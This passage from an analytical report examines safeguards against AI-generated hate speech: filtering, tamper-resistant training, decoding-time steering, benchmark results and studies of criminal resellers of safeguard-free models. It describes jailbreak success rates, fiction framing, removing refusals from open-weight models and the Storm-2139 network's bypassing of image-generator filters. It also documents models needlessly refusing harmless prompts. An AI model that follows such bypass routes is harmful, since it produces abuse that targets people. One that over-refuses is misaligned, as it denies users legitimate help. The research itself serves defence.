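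In December 2025 AISI described early evidence that filtering training data can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, but thought it unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice. In an October 2026 test of open-weight protein models, AISI found that filtering was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

This is a reason to be somewhat less confident than Tse and colleagues, who place filtering among the most durable measures. Filtering takes knowledge out of the model, but an attacker who can find the missing papers can train the model on them. The protection therefore depends on how much time, money and expertise this takes. It could take a lot for a virus, but little for insults, since anyone can copy a day's worth from a badly moderated forum.

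Surana and colleagues summarise earlier work in which developers removed toxic text from the data before training. This reduced the models' toxicity but did not eliminate it, and it risked making them worse at other tasks. The developers also had to retrain the models from scratch, which usually only the original provider of a large model can afford.

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model's safeguards rather than remove its dangerous abilities. During training, developers simulate an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model to bring back the harmful behaviour. They measure how well the attack worked, then adjust the original model so that the same attack would work less well. After many rounds, the model should resist that kind of fine-tuning, but an attacker can use another kind or train for longer.

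A related idea is to edit the parameters that produce toxic text. Surana and colleagues describe one editing method that needs only a single example and a few steps of tuning. Its developers found that it reduced toxicity more thoroughly than ordinary fine-tuning, which may leave the toxic parameters in place. The edit stays in the weights unless someone changes them, which further fine-tuning can do.

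AISI reports limited progress so far in defending open-weight models, even in exploratory academic work. Tamper resistance may still work. A defence that raised the cost of removing refusals from a few dollars to a few thousand would deter many people from doing it themselves, but it would be much less useful once one person had paid and published the modified model.

Hate speech poses a further problem for both approaches. Classifiers that detect abuse have to learn what it looks like, and so do models that help moderators or historians. If a provider could remove everything a model had learned about racist language, the model would repeat coded slurs without recognising them.

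### Steering a model word by word

A provider can also intervene at the moment the model chooses each word. Language models write by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. DExperts, a method from 2021, changes those probabilities by consulting two smaller or equal-sized helpers. Developers fine-tune one, the expert, on harmless comments, and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. The new probability of a token is proportional to

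P(base) × (P(expert) / P(anti-expert))^α

where α sets the strength of the steering. A token that the anti-expert favours and the expert avoids becomes less likely. With invented probabilities for just two possible next words, and α = 1.5 as in the 2026 replication by Surana and colleagues, the calculation comes out like this:

| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
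| An insult | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| A neutral word | 80% | 95% | 50% | 99.7% |

The replication used GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters. Surana and colleagues gave it the openings of sentences taken from the web, had it continue each with up to 20 tokens, and scored the results with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as unsafe. Without steering, 4.2% of the continuations were unsafe, and with DExperts none were. They then used openings from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that denigrate minorities without slurs or swearing. This time 1.5% of the continuations were unsafe.

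Hate speech of this sort is harder to steer away from, probably because its wording is ordinary. If the expert and the anti-expert assign about the same probability to each word of a stereotype phrased as a statistic, the ratio in the formula is close to 1 and the probabilities hardly change. Surana and colleagues give a similar explanation based on the failures they read, noting that the anti-expert had learned mostly from openly toxic comments.

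Their headline comparison between 100% and 98.5% is weaker than it looks. They didn't run GPT-2 on the ToxiGen openings without DExperts, so steering could have removed nine tenths of the unsafe text if the undefended model would have produced 15%, or none of it if the model would have produced 1.5%. They acknowledge that Perspective is poor at recognising implicit hate, so the true share of hateful text could be higher than 1.5%. They also report percentages without the number of prompts. No failures in 300 attempts, for example, would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

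Steering made the model about ten times slower, increasing the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds, which Surana and colleagues interpret as a "double penalty" in which the system needs more computation for difficult prompts and still performs worse. A simpler explanation is that they allowed 30 tokens in that test instead of 20. At the same speed per token, this alone would raise the time to 3.0 seconds.

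The tenfold slowdown may not carry over to larger models either. Running three models of equal size takes roughly three times the computation of running one, so much of the delay probably comes from the software used and from moving data. A large model with two small helper models would slow down proportionally less, but it is unclear whether its writing would stay as good. Surana and colleagues reduced the steering strength from 2.0 to 1.5 because the text sounded unnatural, but they didn't measure quality.

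Supporting other languages takes additional work because each one needs its own expert and anti-expert. An English expert may not recognise an insult in Amharic, for example. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identifies the shortage of good experts and anti-experts as a bottleneck.

### From weapons to hate speech

The methods carry over from weapons to hate speech more easily than their results do. A developer can write rules about threats and slurs as easily as rules about nerve agents, then generate examples and train a classifier on them. This should work well for explicit calls to violence against a minority, because the harm is in the text. Checking an answer together with the conversation should also help, because a user can agree on a code with the model to disguise an insult, just as they can to disguise a weapon recipe.

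But the weapons defences benefit from how rarely their subject comes up. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that OpenAI uses a cascade whose first tier only checks whether the content concerns biology. Most conversations don't, so the checks that need more compute run on a small share of traffic. An equivalent first tier for hate speech would have to look for mentions of religion, ethnicity, disability, sex or migration. It would send much of the world's news, family stories and homework to the later checks, so the cascade would save much less compute. AISI suggests that safeguards are uneven partly for a related reason, because providers can more easily defend subjects that have few harmless uses.

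Biological misuse also requires accuracy that an abusive post does not. A universal jailbreak for it has to produce correct instructions many times over, and one wrong step can ruin the project. Davies draws this distinction between universal jailbreaks and a "one off" in which a model says something toxic. He adds that a model can look very robust in its provider's safety report, and people can still post examples of its toxic output soon after release. Both can be true of the same model because the report describes its best-defended subjects.

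For that reason, the 7-hour figure shouldn't be applied to hate speech. The 10-minute figure for other harmful requests is probably closer, although AISI doesn't say how much of that category was hate speech. AISI also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a protected subject.

If hate speech had the protection that biology has, a jailbreak would take 7 hours of expert work. Someone who wanted a single abusive post would almost certainly write it by hand instead. Spread over 10,000 posts, however, 7 hours is only about 2.5 seconds per post, and a 10-minute jailbreak is 0.06 seconds per post. Both figures are trivial, so making jailbreaks harder to find does little against mass production unless the provider also repairs them sooner. If the provider repairs the jailbreak after 100 posts, the 7 hours come to more than 4 minutes per post,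 which is about as long as a human writer would take. OpenAI's plans for Astra include a round-the-clock team to respond to new jailbreaks. For hate speech, the speed of such a team may matter more than the time needed to find a jailbreak.

With open-weight models, nearly every defence is less effective against abuse, because abuse requires little skill. GPT-2 Small could not help anyone make a weapon, but one in 25 of its continuations was toxic, even though nobody had asked for that. A filter or a tamper-resistant model that set attackers back several years in biology would still leave them with models that can generate insults.

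### The cost of refusing too much

A provider could stop more hate speech by refusing everything that resembles it, but this would also block people with good reasons to discuss it. Surana and colleagues give the example of a blocklist containing the word "kill", which prevents a doctor from asking about killing cancer cells. Trained classifiers make subtler mistakes. Perspective, for example, sometimes flags African American Vernacular English as toxic, so a strict filter built on it would silence some of the people that rules against hate speech are meant to protect.

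When abuse is rare, a classifier with low error rates can still block more legitimate requests than abusive ones. For example, if 500 of 100,000 requests that mention a religious group sought abusive text (the 500 is an invented number), a classifier that caught 95% of the abuse and wrongly flagged 2% of everything else would block 475 abusive requests and 1,990 legitimate ones. About four in five blocked requests would be legitimate. Halving the false alarms would still leave 995 legitimate requests blocked, more than the number of abusive ones.

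Some of those innocent requests are attempts to reduce hatred. Detoxification means rewriting an abusive text to remove the abuse while keeping its point. A newspaper might offer this to a reader whose angry comment about a new mosque would otherwise be deleted. The survey of multilingual toxicity describes one common arrangement, in which a model drafts a text, a detector checks it, and a model rewrites anything toxic. The rewriting model has to read the abuse to remove it. If its safeguard makes it refuse hateful input, it blocks detoxification, which is itself a safeguard, and the newspaper deletes the comment after all.

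Refusals here achieve little, since the user already has the hateful text and wants it made less hateful. They may also be more common in some languages than in others. Developers often handle other languages by translating the text into English, detoxifying it and translating it back. According to the survey, this can shift the meaning and erase cultural signals that matter to the reader. An affectionate insult between friends might become a formal complaint, or a coded slur might end up looking polite.

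A model needs to distinguish a request to transform hateful material from a request to create it, which depends on training as much as on filtering. Some evidence suggests that providers can reduce harmful answers and needless refusals together. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects, including when the danger comes from the wider context and not from an explicit request. This assessment is the company's own and covers harmful requests in general. For hacking, where Astra's ability is greatest, OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

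OpenAI also refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Applying the same approach to hate speech would spare most users the strictest filter. However, moderators and researchers could be classed as higher-risk, because their accounts would contain many slurs and threats and could look much like those of the people they study.

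## Experiments in generating hate speech

Researchers have also tested directly whether models will write hate speech. Their results range from no hateful answers in 1,836 attempts to hateful answers in more than two-thirds of attempts. Models do differ that much, but the results also depend on how the researchers asked and which answers they counted as hateful.

### Early tests

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Creatively malicious prompt engineering* (Patel and Sattler, 2023) reported experiments with GPT-3 for the security company WithSecure. One of the seven uses studied was writing social media messages to harass individuals or damage a brand. Patel and Sattler concluded that such models could drive cybercrime. The experiments demonstrated what GPT-3 could produce, so they give no refusal rate to compare with later models.

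A team of terrorism researchers ran a larger test that July and August. They put ten requests to five chatbots, with and without eight jailbreaks they had found online, and collected 2,250 responses, about half of which were relevant answers. Most of the requests concerned terrorism. The category closest to hate speech was polarising or emotional content, which had the highest success rate, at 87%. That figure is unreliable because each category contained only two requests and any relevant answer counted as a success, however vague.

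Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 35% for direct requests. The jailbreaks made almost no difference overall (50% with them, 49% without). The researchers had picked short jailbreaks that were easy to find, and providers had probably found them too.

The differences between products are more relevant to supplementary systems. Three of the five products ran on GPT-4 at the time, but their success rates were 38% for ChatGPT, 54% for an app called Nova and 75% for the search service Perplexity. The software around the model seems to have made a large difference, although web search may have helped Perplexity give relevant answers.

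Piot and Parapar (2024), in *Decoding Hate*, studied how models reply to hateful messages that don't request anything. They gave seven models hateful English messages from two collections, and a classifier judged the replies. It rated under 5% of GPT-4's replies as hateful on either collection. The figures were 68% and 35% for the open-weight Llama 2, and 59% and 43% for Mistral. Human annotators who labelled 1,600 replies also found the most hate in those from open-weight models. The GPT models mostly argued against the user's message, while Gemini often declined to engage. Adding Mistral's own "safe" system prompt more than halved the model's hateful replies, but anyone running a downloaded copy can leave that prompt out.

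### Hosted and open-weight models compared

The clearest comparison over time comes from a rerun of *HateBench* (2025), a benchmark for hate speech detectors. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026), Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the step in which models generate the test material and added three newer models. They wrote three hostile and three neutral or positive requests about each of 34 groups. They gave each model every request three times unmodified and three times inside each of two known jailbreaks, for a total of 1,836 attempts per model.

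| Model | Type | Hateful outputs, original test | Hateful outputs, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Hosted | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | Hosted | 312 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Hosted | not tested | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | not tested | 0 |
| Vicuna | Open-weight | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | Open-weight | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | Open-weight | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | Open-weight | 310 | 742 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Open-weight | not tested | 1,253 |

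The hosted models improved. Neither jailbreak still worked on GPT-4, and only one still worked on GPT-3.5. The older open-weight models appear to have got worse, even though Becker and colleagues used the same versions as the original test. That apparent decline must come from chance, the test setup or the labelling, so smaller changes in such tests may mean little, but the fall from 312 to zero is harder to explain by these factors.

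gpt-oss-20b also produced no hate speech, so an open-weight model can refuse as consistently as a hosted one when its provider releases it. But zero in 1,836 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.16% on requests like these, and it says little about other jailbreaks.

Only 918 of the requests to Mistral were hostile, so at least 335 of its outputs labelled hateful were answers to neutral or positive requests. Some of those labels may be wrong, because jailbroken models often swore even when they weren't attacking anyone. Across all nine models, the jailbreaks raised the share of hateful outputs from 13% to 39%, a much larger effect than in the 2023 trials.

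The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared 17 open-weight models with two hosted ones. It ran the tests in September 2025, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025). ADL's *The Safety Divide* reports that researchers sent each model ten prompts, ten times each. The prompts covered antisemitic tropes, Holocaust denial, explosives and illegal guns. When asked for material denying the Holocaust, the open-weight models produced harmful content 14% of the time. None of them refused a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

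The 14% average means that about 24 of the 170 responses were harmful. Three models that nearly always complied could account for all of them, or most of the 17 models could have complied once or twice. The first case would be worse, because an abuser could choose one of those three models.

Of the two hosted models, GPT-4o refused 82% of the time and produced no harmful content by ADL's count. The newer GPT-5 refused 69% of the time and produced harmful content in 26% of its responses, compared with 5% for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

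*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 report on a pilot by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, also found that whether a model was hosted was a poor guide to its safety. The report covers nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, which is open-weight, ranked safest. Two other open-weight models, whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot tested terrorism requests rather than hate speech, but its results suggest that the important divide is between altered and unaltered models. Most hate speech tests of open-weight models use unaltered ones, so they measure how the provider trained the model and underestimate what a determined abuser could get from it.

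### Who decides what is hateful

Becker and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to label the outputs. They checked 900 outputs by hand and disagreed with 112 of the labels. GPT-5-mini had labeled harmless text as hateful 58 times and hateful text as harmless 19 times, so the totals in the table are probably somewhat too high. For OPT, they disagreed with 36% of the labels, mostly because GPT-5-mini had labeled text as hateful that they considered harmless. This may explain much of OPT's apparent increase.

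ADL searched for keywords instead, and had people review some of the results. Its list of harmful words included "racist", which a model might well use to criticise a stereotype. ADL says it focused on unambiguous terms but may still have misclassified some responses. Such errors could have affected GPT-5 in particular, because it often discussed a trope and explained what was wrong with it, whereas GPT-4o refused.

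ADL then combined three rates into a "guardrail score":

score = *a* × refusal rate + *b* × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (1 − harmful rate)

Evasion here means adding a disclaimer and then supplying the harmful content anyway. The weights *a* and *b* vary between prompts. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2 (invented values), a model that refuses everything scores 1, while a model that never refuses but rebuts every stereotype without producing anything harmful scores only 0.6. That is close to the 0.57 that ADL gave Gemma-3, its worst performer. ADL acknowledges the problem, and it left gpt-oss-20b, which scored 0.99 largely by refusing nearly everything, out of most of its final results.

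Refusal rates are a poor measure of harmful output. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on both harmless and harmful prompts. How often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On one general safety benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were under 1%. They used two models as judges, whose ratings largely matched on needless refusals but often differed on whether an answer was harmful.

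Researchers can get almost opposite results from models with the same name. On ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written statements about minorities, Al Hasan and Biswas found that successive Llama models gave unsafe responses to fewer than 0.12% of toxic prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports a probability of over 98% that Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B would respond to toxic prompts with toxic text. There are at least three likely reasons for the gap:

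- The second test treated instruction-tuned variants separately, so its Llama 3.1 was probably the base model, which has had no training to refuse.
- Al Hasan and Biswas put each prompt in the chat format that the model's developer intended. A model that receives bare text may treat it as an unfinished document and continue in the same tone. This may also be why Piot and Parapar found so much hate in Llama's replies.
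- Al Hasan and Biswas took one answer per prompt, at a setting that makes the model choose its likeliest words. The other test used a measure called toxicity probability, which researchers usually define as the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts.

The third reason alone can make a big difference. If each attempt has a 15% chance of producing toxic text, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.85²⁵, or 98%. Both ways of counting are valid. The single-attempt rate better describes what an ordinary user will encounter, while the 25-attempt rate is closer to what someone who can keep trying will encounter.

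The tests also gave conflicting results on which groups models protect least. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models are weakest against attacks on disabled people, and their most extreme result is that Airavata responded unsafely to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability. In Becker and colleagues' data, disability and sexuality had the lowest shares of hateful output, and religion had the highest. Most of the hateful text in that test came from jailbroken models, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy as a judge varied between groups, so neither ranking looks reliable.

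The evidence of overprotection is easier to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jews and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's examples, a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, and a Llama model declined to respond in case the answer seemed discriminatory.

### Volume and hate without slurs

ToxiGen was an experiment in mass-producing hate speech, intended to improve its detection. Microsoft's *(De)ToxiGen* explains that detectors had learned from hateful examples that tended to contain slurs and neutral examples that rarely mentioned minorities. They therefore flagged harmless sentences about minorities and missed hateful ones that were politely worded.

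Researchers used a large language model to produce a collection of 274,000 neutral and hateful statements. For 260,000 of them, they collected neutral and subtly hateful statements about 13 groups and had the model write more in the same style. For the other 14,000 or so, they used a hate speech detector's scores to steer the model's choice of words towards text that the detector would misclassify.

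The total therefore overstates how much hate speech the model wrote. Human raters checked a sample and found that hateful examples led to hateful text 68% of the time. If half of the 260,000 statements came from hateful examples, about 88,000 statements were hateful as intended. That would be a very large amount of material for a campaign, and it was produced in 2022 with a model far weaker than today's.

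Steering helped statements evade detection but made them less reliably hateful. Statements written with steering evaded HateBERT, a hate speech detector, 26% of the time, compared with 17% for those written without it. But among statements that started from hateful examples, only 40% were hateful with steering, compared with 68% without it. An abuser who wanted text that was both hateful and hard to detect would have had to discard much of the output.

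For 90.5% of the machine-written statements, most raters thought the writer was a person. They were reading single sentences out of context, which offer few clues that a machine wrote them, but many abusive posts are single sentences too. The researchers themselves had trouble deciding whether some of the statements were hateful. That uncertainty affects every later test that uses ToxiGen and would also affect a moderator reading the same sentences on a social network.

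The collection did serve its purpose. Detectors with further training on ToxiGen improved significantly on three sets of human-written text.

### Images and video

Video generators have refused hateful requests less consistently than the best chatbots. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* tested 50 prompts on each of four generators between August and October 2025. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30, Google's Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra's Character-3 refused two, and OpenAI's older Sora 1 refused none. The four tools produced videos for 79% of the requests, although some of the videos didn't match the prompt closely.

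ADL used different prompts for its chatbot tests, so its results don't prove that safeguards are weaker for video than for text. Sora 2's refusal rate of 60% isn't far below GPT-5's 69%. The difference between OpenAI's two video generators is much larger, which suggests that a product's age matters at least as much as its medium.

Sora 2 had more safeguards than a chatbot needs. According to The Algemeiner's *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI’s New Sora 2 App* (2025), OpenAI said that it checked the prompt, multiple frames of the video and a transcript of the audio. ADL had earlier given OpenAI some of the prompts it had tested on Sora 1, and Sora 2 refused several of these. Sora 2 might therefore refuse a smaller share of entirely new prompts.

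Many of ADL's prompts depended on knowledge of extremist slang and symbols. All four generators made a cartoon of a child in a shirt bearing the name of a network that exploits children. The name is a number, and Sora 2 added a cheerful line of dialogue about how lucky the number was. Sora 2 apparently missed the reference, so training it to refuse hateful requests more firmly would not have helped. Other prompts needed no special knowledge. When one openly described a medieval myth about Jews and blood, Sora 2 refused, but the other three generators depicted it.

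A picture and a caption can each be harmless alone but form a hateful meme together. In their review of recent research, Becker and colleagues note that current multimodal models still have difficulty recognising such memes. Safeguards with the same difficulty can't reliably prevent a model from making them.

### Languages other than English

Most of these researchers tested only English. ADL's *Lost in Translation* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian in March 2026. The questions concerned antisemitism and the war in Iran, and some contained antisemitic assumptions. All four chatbots were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian. For example, Gemini objected to a derogatory adjective about Jews when answering in English, but in Persian it mostly treated the question as one about international politics.

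ADL suggests that the training data is partly responsible. The adjective is common in everyday Persian, and Persian has much less writing that explains why such language is antisemitic. Some of the differences between the English and Persian answers were unrelated to hatred. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones, and several models' Persian answers did not seem to reflect that the war had started.

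The direction of the result is believable, but its size is uncertain. ADL's analysts worked from machine translations of the Persian answers, and a native speaker checked a random sample of only 20. Translation can make a firm statement sound weaker. ADL also reports 800 responses, but asking eight prompts ten times each in two languages on four chatbots would give 640.

The test measured whether chatbots would challenge hatred, not whether they would refuse to write it. A model could fail to object to a prejudiced question and still refuse to produce a hundred abusive posts. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found that ten leading chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, and made more false claims in those languages and in Spanish than in English. But the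 audit covered false news claims and counted not answering as a failure, whereas a test of hate speech safeguards would count a refusal as a success. It is therefore plausible that chatbots refuse to write hate speech less reliably outside English, but neither test measured this.

### How closely the tests resemble real use

In *Say it's only fictional*, a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Molas and Lopes (2024) criticise laboratory tests for not revealing which tactics extremists actually use. They instead followed far-right discussions on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit from late 2023 to summer 2024. They selected 337 relevant items from over a hundred posts, 7,082 replies, and thousands of images and videos.

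Researchers found that far-right users often worked together to get past safeguards, sharing what they learned. Laboratory tests usually treat each attempt as separate, so they miss this effect. The users were also interested in music, images and video, while most academic tests cover only text.

Molas and Lopes searched for posts that mentioned AI, so they would have missed people who used it without saying so. They also included images that only appeared to be AI-generated. Because people are more likely to share successes than refusals, the 337 items can't show how often the safeguards worked.

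The reason a user gives for a request also affects whether a model complies. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. An abuser has no reason to announce a harmful purpose, so tests with openly hostile requests may make models look safer than they are.

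Other tests exclude abusers by design. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 conversations meant to resemble those of average users. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100. The models did worst at summarising documents, partly because they summarised hateful arguments without objecting to them. This is a fair concern if a student might take the summary as fact, but a moderator or journalist may need an accurate summary without a rebuttal. A low score on this task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is easy to misuse.

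Results for hosted models go out of date quickly, as the rerun of HateBench illustrates, while results for a particular open-weight model last longer because its files don't change. None of the hate speech tests described here includes a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

None of these experiments measured how much work a model saves an abuser or how the text affects the people it targets, and a compliance rate doesn't show either. If a model complied with 14% of requests, as the open-weight models ADL tested did for Holocaust denial, producing 10,000 harmful texts would take about 71,000 requests. How much this hinders an abuser depends mainly on whether a provider is monitoring the requests.

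## Field studies of services that resell models without their safeguards

People who want a model without safeguards can buy access to one instead of bypassing the safeguards themselves. Researchers have bought access to the wrapper services that sell such models, read their code and followed their payments. Most of what they found was other companies' models, renamed and sold for fraud, hacking or making sexual images.

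### Fourteen services in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), short for "malicious LLM applications", was the first systematic study of the market. The team, at Indiana University Bloomington, searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 terms related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 12 October 2023. GPT-4 made a first selection and the researchers checked the text and images by hand, which left 25 listings by 11 sellers, advertising 14 services.

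The market was small, at about one listing in 530, but it grew from two listings to 12 during July and August 2023.

The team then tried to obtain the products and got nine, two as free samples and seven by paying. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the researchers' money and sent nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it worked, and refused to deal with them. The study therefore has no first-hand evidence of what WormGPT or FraudGPT could do, although the press had written about these two the most.

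Lin and colleagues also examined free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two platforms where anyone can publish a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model. They counted a chatbot as malicious if it gave at least one usable answer in three attempts at a request for malware, a phishing email or a phishing website. They found 198, of which 174 ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. The team reported its findings to both platforms in autumn 2023, but 150 of the 198 were still available the following March.

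### Tracing the underlying models

Sellers rarely reveal whose model they use, so the researchers had to work it out. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as source code, which named two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. BadGPT's network traffic and the page on which XXXGPT ran both pointed to GPT-3.5. Two others, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreaks and cost a few forum tokens.

DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT left only clues, such as a model name in the traffic or a claim on the seller's page. For these three, the team trained a classifier to recognise a model by its writing:

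1. The researchers chose six candidate models.
2. They sent each one 20 malicious coding requests, at 21 settings for how random its answers should be, six times per setting. That makes 15,120 requests, of which six failed.
3. They trained the classifier to match each answer with the model that wrote it. In tests on answers it had not been trained on, its precision and recall were both 0.87, so it was usually but not always right.
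4. They gave it answers from the three services.

The classifier attributed DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to an altered version of Llama 2, an open-weight model. It could choose only among the six candidate models, so it would have misidentified any service running on another model. But its answers agreed with the clues the team already had, which makes them more believable.

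Six of the seven services with a known model depended on OpenAI. Three of the six had few safeguards to override because they used Davinci models, which Lin and colleagues class as "uncensored". The code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT contained no jailbreak. The sellers charged for access to older models that mostly didn't refuse requests.

Because of this dependence, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models on 4 January 2024. By March only four of the nine products still worked, including FreedomGPT, the one with an open-weight model.

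### Weak products and uncertain earnings

The products varied greatly in quality. When the team asked for malicious code, 67% of EscapeGPT's answers compiled (a basic check that a program can run), compared with 5% of XXXGPT's. Price did not reliably indicate quality, since 57% of answers compiled from Evil-GPT, which cost $10, compared with 22% from BadGPT, which cost $120 a month. The researchers also asked all nine services for programs to exploit two known vulnerabilities in one piece of software. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked.

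The services did better at writing phishing emails, though still not well. All of WolfGPT's emails were easy to read, and two-thirds got past a spam filter. But in a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5. They also suspected more than a third of the legitimate emails, so they were probably more alert than people reading their own mail. The survey left out sender addresses and links, which often reveal that a real email is phishing.

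These results are better evidence about malware than about hate speech, because a service that was useless to a hacker in 2023 could have been good enough for someone who wanted insults.

Lin and colleagues also compared the paid services with free, public jailbreaks and found that the results could be very similar, so buyers were paying largely for convenience. Prices were usually modest. Subscriptions went up to $199 a month, while one conventional computer worm on the same kind of forum cost $399.

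The only evidence about earnings concerns WormGPT. The team found two cryptocurrency addresses that its seller used, and counted 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The amounts matched the advertised prices. However, WormGPT was one of the services that the researchers paid for but never received, and other buyers complained of the same thing. Some of the $28,325 may therefore have come from buyers who received nothing, so the total may overstate how many people used the product. A Sophos security specialist quoted in Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* said that scammers often target less skilled scammers.

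WormGPT's creator tried to put safeguards back. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the 23-year-old Portuguese programmer had begun restricting the tool after customers tried to make ransomware and phishing scams with it. He described the result as "a more controlled environment". He later closed the project, blaming media pressure, but new versions appeared under the same name. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that the security company Cato Networks traced later versions to models from xAI and Mistral. The Record adds that these versions were adaptations of existing models, not new ones.

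### Storm-2139 and the resale of stolen access

WolfGPT's code shows how little a wrapper service needs to contain. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 was more elaborate, if Microsoft's allegations are correct. It involved the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. A business's software identifies it as a customer by sending an access key, a string of characters, with each request. Anyone else who has the key can also send requests, and Microsoft bills the business for them.

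Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into three tiers:

- Creators wrote the tools that made the abuse possible.
- Providers modified these tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price.
- Users made the images, which often showed celebrities in sexual situations.

According to Microsoft, members collected keys that customers had left publicly exposed and used them to get into customers' accounts. They then altered what the services could do and resold the access with detailed instructions for making forbidden content. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that custom software bypassed the safety measures around DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. It also says that some of the defendants' tools worked with other companies'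 AI services, including Google's.

The software bypassed the content filters, and the stolen keys defeated account monitoring because the abuse appeared in the records of an honest business. Suspending the business's account would punish the victim, and the network could switch to another stolen key. Sun and colleagues' argument about accounts that a provider cannot link applies here, except that these accounts already had real customers and a history of innocent use.

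Some users in the network may have wanted a model that someone else was paying for, rather than forbidden content. Microsoft accuses four of the seven unnamed users of making misogynist, non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. It says the other three gained access unlawfully but did not appear to make anything that broke its terms of use.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft relied on laws against computer fraud, circumventing copyright protection, trademark abuse and racketeering. None of these laws is specifically about AI or harmful content. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website it considered essential to the operation. The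 filings became public in January 2025.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed the proposed amended complaint, naming four defendants who Microsoft said appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

The allegations remain unproven, and there is no sign of a final judgment. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a summary of the court record, mentions the seizure but no verdict. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases that runs to June 2026, also reports only a court-ordered seizure. The list includes prison sentences for the members of another network, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned a victory in this case.

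Microsoft says that the seizure disrupted the network and had a powerful deterrent effect. Its evidence is that members began to blame each other and that some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Someone emailed the lawyers to say that a single provider had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspected that several such emails came from members trying to shift the blame. The quarrels show that members were worried, but they don't show that members or their customers stopped. The trade in keys also isn't confined to one network. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller offering brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

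### Kriminal

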